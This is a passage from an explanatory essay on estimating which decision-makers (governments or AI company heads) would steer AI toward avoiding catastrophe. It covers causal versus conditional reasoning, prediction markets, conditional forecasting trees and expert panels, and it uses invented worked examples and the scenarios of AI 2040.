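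The answer also depends on which point in time is considered. In *AI 2040*, the new president picks the policy in 2029 under every plan, so one could reasonably say that the president makes the most important choice in all of these futures. In the race, the president chooses to leave the companies alone. The percentages for company heads measure who runs things afterwards.

Control can also change hands later. One *AI 2040* author estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that Plan A's agreement would dissolve or badly weaken by about 2040. Two governments might therefore make the decisions for eight years and then lose control to companies in a renewed race. The table would count that whole future as one in which governments decided.

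### Why a large share is not leverage

Company heads have a large share of the good futures, 44 per cent, mostly because they are likely to be in charge. Their plans have the lowest success rates of the five, so this share is not a reason to give them more power.

The effect of changing the decision-maker depends on the difference in success rates. If a campaign moved 10 percentage points of probability from the race to the verified slowdown, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points (10 × (0.72 − 0.25)). Moving them to domestic regulation instead would add 2 points, and moving them to Plan C would add 1.5.

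People can also have an effect by making a plan safer without making it more likely. If safety researchers raised the race's chance of avoiding a takeover by 10 percentage points, the overall chance would rise by 3.75 points. The same improvement to Plan A would add only 0.9 points, because Plan A is much less likely than the race. This reasoning supports Greenblatt's (2025) advice to work on the less safe plans in his ranking.

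Someone deciding where to work needs to know how likely each plan is to be tried, how likely it is to avoid catastrophe if tried, and how much their own effort could change either probability. A plan's share of the futures that avoid catastrophe combines the first two and leaves out the third.

Success rates can also mislead. Lifland's figures are meant to estimate what would happen if someone attempted a plan, which is the right thing to estimate. Forecasters who instead estimate how often treaties coincide with good outcomes may overstate how much a treaty helps, because the conditions that lead governments to sign one may also make disaster less likely.

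In an invented example, 40 out of 100 futures have an early AI accident that frightens everybody but does no lasting harm. After the accident, companies become more careful and governments usually sign a treaty. Governments seldom sign one without an accident. A treaty raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by exactly 10 percentage points, whether or not there was an accident.

| | Treaty | No treaty, companies decide |
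|---|---|---|
| Early accident | 30 futures, of which 21 avoid catastrophe (70%) | 10 futures, of which 6 avoid it (60%) |
| No early accident | 10 futures, of which 3 avoid it (30%) | 50 futures, of which 10 avoid it (20%) |
| All futures | 40 futures, of which 24 avoid it (60%) | 60 futures, of which 16 avoid it (27%) |

A treaty improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by less than a third of the 33-point difference in the bottom row. Most of that difference comes from the accident. If diplomats got a treaty signed in all 50 of the futures with neither an accident nor a treaty, five more of them would avoid catastrophe, rather than the 17 or so that a reader would estimate from the bottom row alone.

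Statisticians distinguish between conditioning on an event, which means looking only at the cases where it happened, and intervening to make it happen, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as "do". In this example, P(avoid | treaty) is 60 per cent, but P(avoid | do(treaty)), the chance of avoiding catastrophe if every future had a treaty, is 46 per cent (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30). If no future had one, the chance would be 36 per cent, which gives the true difference of 10 points.

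The written scenarios differ in the same way. *AI 2027* conditions on success in its slowdown ending, so the committee in that ending illustrates who might be in charge if things went well. Plan A comes closer to an intervention, because AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts only what would follow if they did.

The story fixes the president's choice but also depicts one of the luckier outcomes of that choice, so it is not a pure intervention. AI Futures Project says that the plan succeeds in the story "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time", but thinks it could well fail in reality. An estimate of the choice's effect has to include the cases where the plan fails, as Lifland's 72 per cent does.

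### A prediction market on why AGI might turn out well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, asked a similar question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mainly with play money: "If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?" Traders buy shares in possible answers, such as humanity coordinating to prevent unsafe AI, and an answer's price rises if many of them favour it.

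This market does not directly provide the conditional forecast that the calculation above tries to build from parts, because its answers are reasons catastrophe was avoided and do not identify who decided. Humanity could coordinate through a treaty between two governments or through an agreement among company heads, and alignment could turn out to be easy whoever was in charge. To use the prices here, someone would need to split each reason's probability between decision-makers, without market prices to base the split on.

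Settling the bets would be harder still. Yudkowsky's definition of an okay outcome requires, among other things, that the future achieve at least 20 per cent of its potential value, which nobody knows how to measure. Someone would also have to decide what caused the outcome, and historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. Traders are therefore betting partly on the opinions of whoever will settle the question, and those opinions may have little to do with why AI went well.

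Another difficulty with prediction markets is that traders may have to wait decades to be paid. Suppose a trader thinks an answer has a 50 per cent chance of paying a dollar in 20 years, and she could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere. The bet is worth about 19 cents to her today. She has little reason to correct a price she thinks is somewhat wrong, because her money would earn more in a savings account. Play money avoids the lost interest but gives her less reason to care whether she is right.

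Also, a market about good futures with superintelligence pays out only in worlds where its traders may no longer need the money. If Americans were receiving the $1 million a year that Plan A imagines, a few hundred dollars from an old bet would hardly matter.

### Markets that compare two policies

A different kind of conditional market compares policies. In one market, traders bet on whether the world will avoid catastrophe if the United States and China sign a treaty. In another, they bet on whether it will avoid catastrophe if the two countries do not sign. Once it is clear which condition was met, the operator cancels the trades in the other market and returns the money. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments could use such markets to choose policies.

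Even if traders were perfectly informed, the markets in the invented case above would settle at 60 and 27 cents. Both prices would be correct conditional forecasts, but a president who treated the gap between them as the benefit of signing would overestimate that benefit threefold, because the prices would also reflect that treaties tend to follow accidents.

Four markets, one for each combination of accident and treaty, would show the true difference of 10 points. This works if people know which factors to include, but there could be dozens, from the president's character to the difficulty of alignment, and each one doubles the number of markets and divides the traders among them. A more thorough remedy is to make the decision at random in some cases, as medical trials do, so that the policy is unrelated to everything else. But a president could not sensibly decide at random whether to sign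 a treaty on superintelligence.

Traders also have little reason to study what would happen under a very unlikely condition. If they think a treaty has a 3 per cent chance, the lowest of the authors' odds for Plan A, they expect a 97 per cent chance that the operator will cancel their trades. Few will spend a week studying how a treaty would work on those odds.

### Conditional trees

When a question will take decades to resolve, forecasters can look for earlier events that bear on the answer. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), asking which nearer events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The answers form a tree that branches on whether each event happens, with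 a new estimate at the end of each path.

The institute then ranked the questions by how much a forecaster should expect to learn from them. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 40 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
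| The US and China sign a verified agreement | 10% | 67% | 37% | 5.4 points |
| Congress gives officials the power to halt a training run | 50% | 45% | 35% | 5 points |

The agreement would change the forecaster's mind a lot, but it probably will not happen, and its absence would barely change the forecast. The law would matter less but is much harder to predict. On average the two questions are about equally informative, which is not obvious from reading them. The institute found that questions from its interviews were, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites.

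A tree of conditional forecasts about who will decide could branch on whether a government takes control of a frontier developer, whether a board stops a training run against its chief executive's wishes, or whether China admits foreign inspectors. All of these questions could have clear answers within a few years. But conditional forecasts don't isolate the effect of each event. If a forecaster's estimate rises from 40 to 67 per cent after rivals sign an agreement, part of the rise may reflect the kind of world in which rivals sign agreements, rather than the effect of the agreement itself. The events worth watching can therefore differ from those worth bringing about.

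### Expert panels

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred specialists, as well as superforecasters, about AI's progress and effects. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see how their views change and check their shorter-term predictions against what happened. Six people wrote *AI 2040*, working on the same document for a year, and surveying a large panel would show how unusual their views are.

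Forecasters who have predicted benchmark scores well a year ahead may not do as well on a question about presidents and superintelligence. Experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of how the Chinese government would respond to an offer, and diplomats may know little about alignment. Averaging both groups' answers could give a worse estimate than using each group's answer only for the part it understands.

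Still, a panel could fix the most obvious defect in the calculation with *AI 2040*'s figures. Each member could estimate how likely each group is to end up in charge and how likely the world would then be to avoid each of the three catastrophes. Multiplying one member's estimates together would keep different people's beliefs from being mixed, and analysts could average the resulting shares afterwards. To estimate leverage, members would also need to say how the chance of avoiding catastrophe would change if a group gained control for some unrelated reason, with everything else about the world unchanged. People find such questions difficult, and nobody will ever be able to score the answers. But the two sets of questions would let a member report both a belief that company heads would be in charge in half of the good futures and a belief that handing them control would make things worse.
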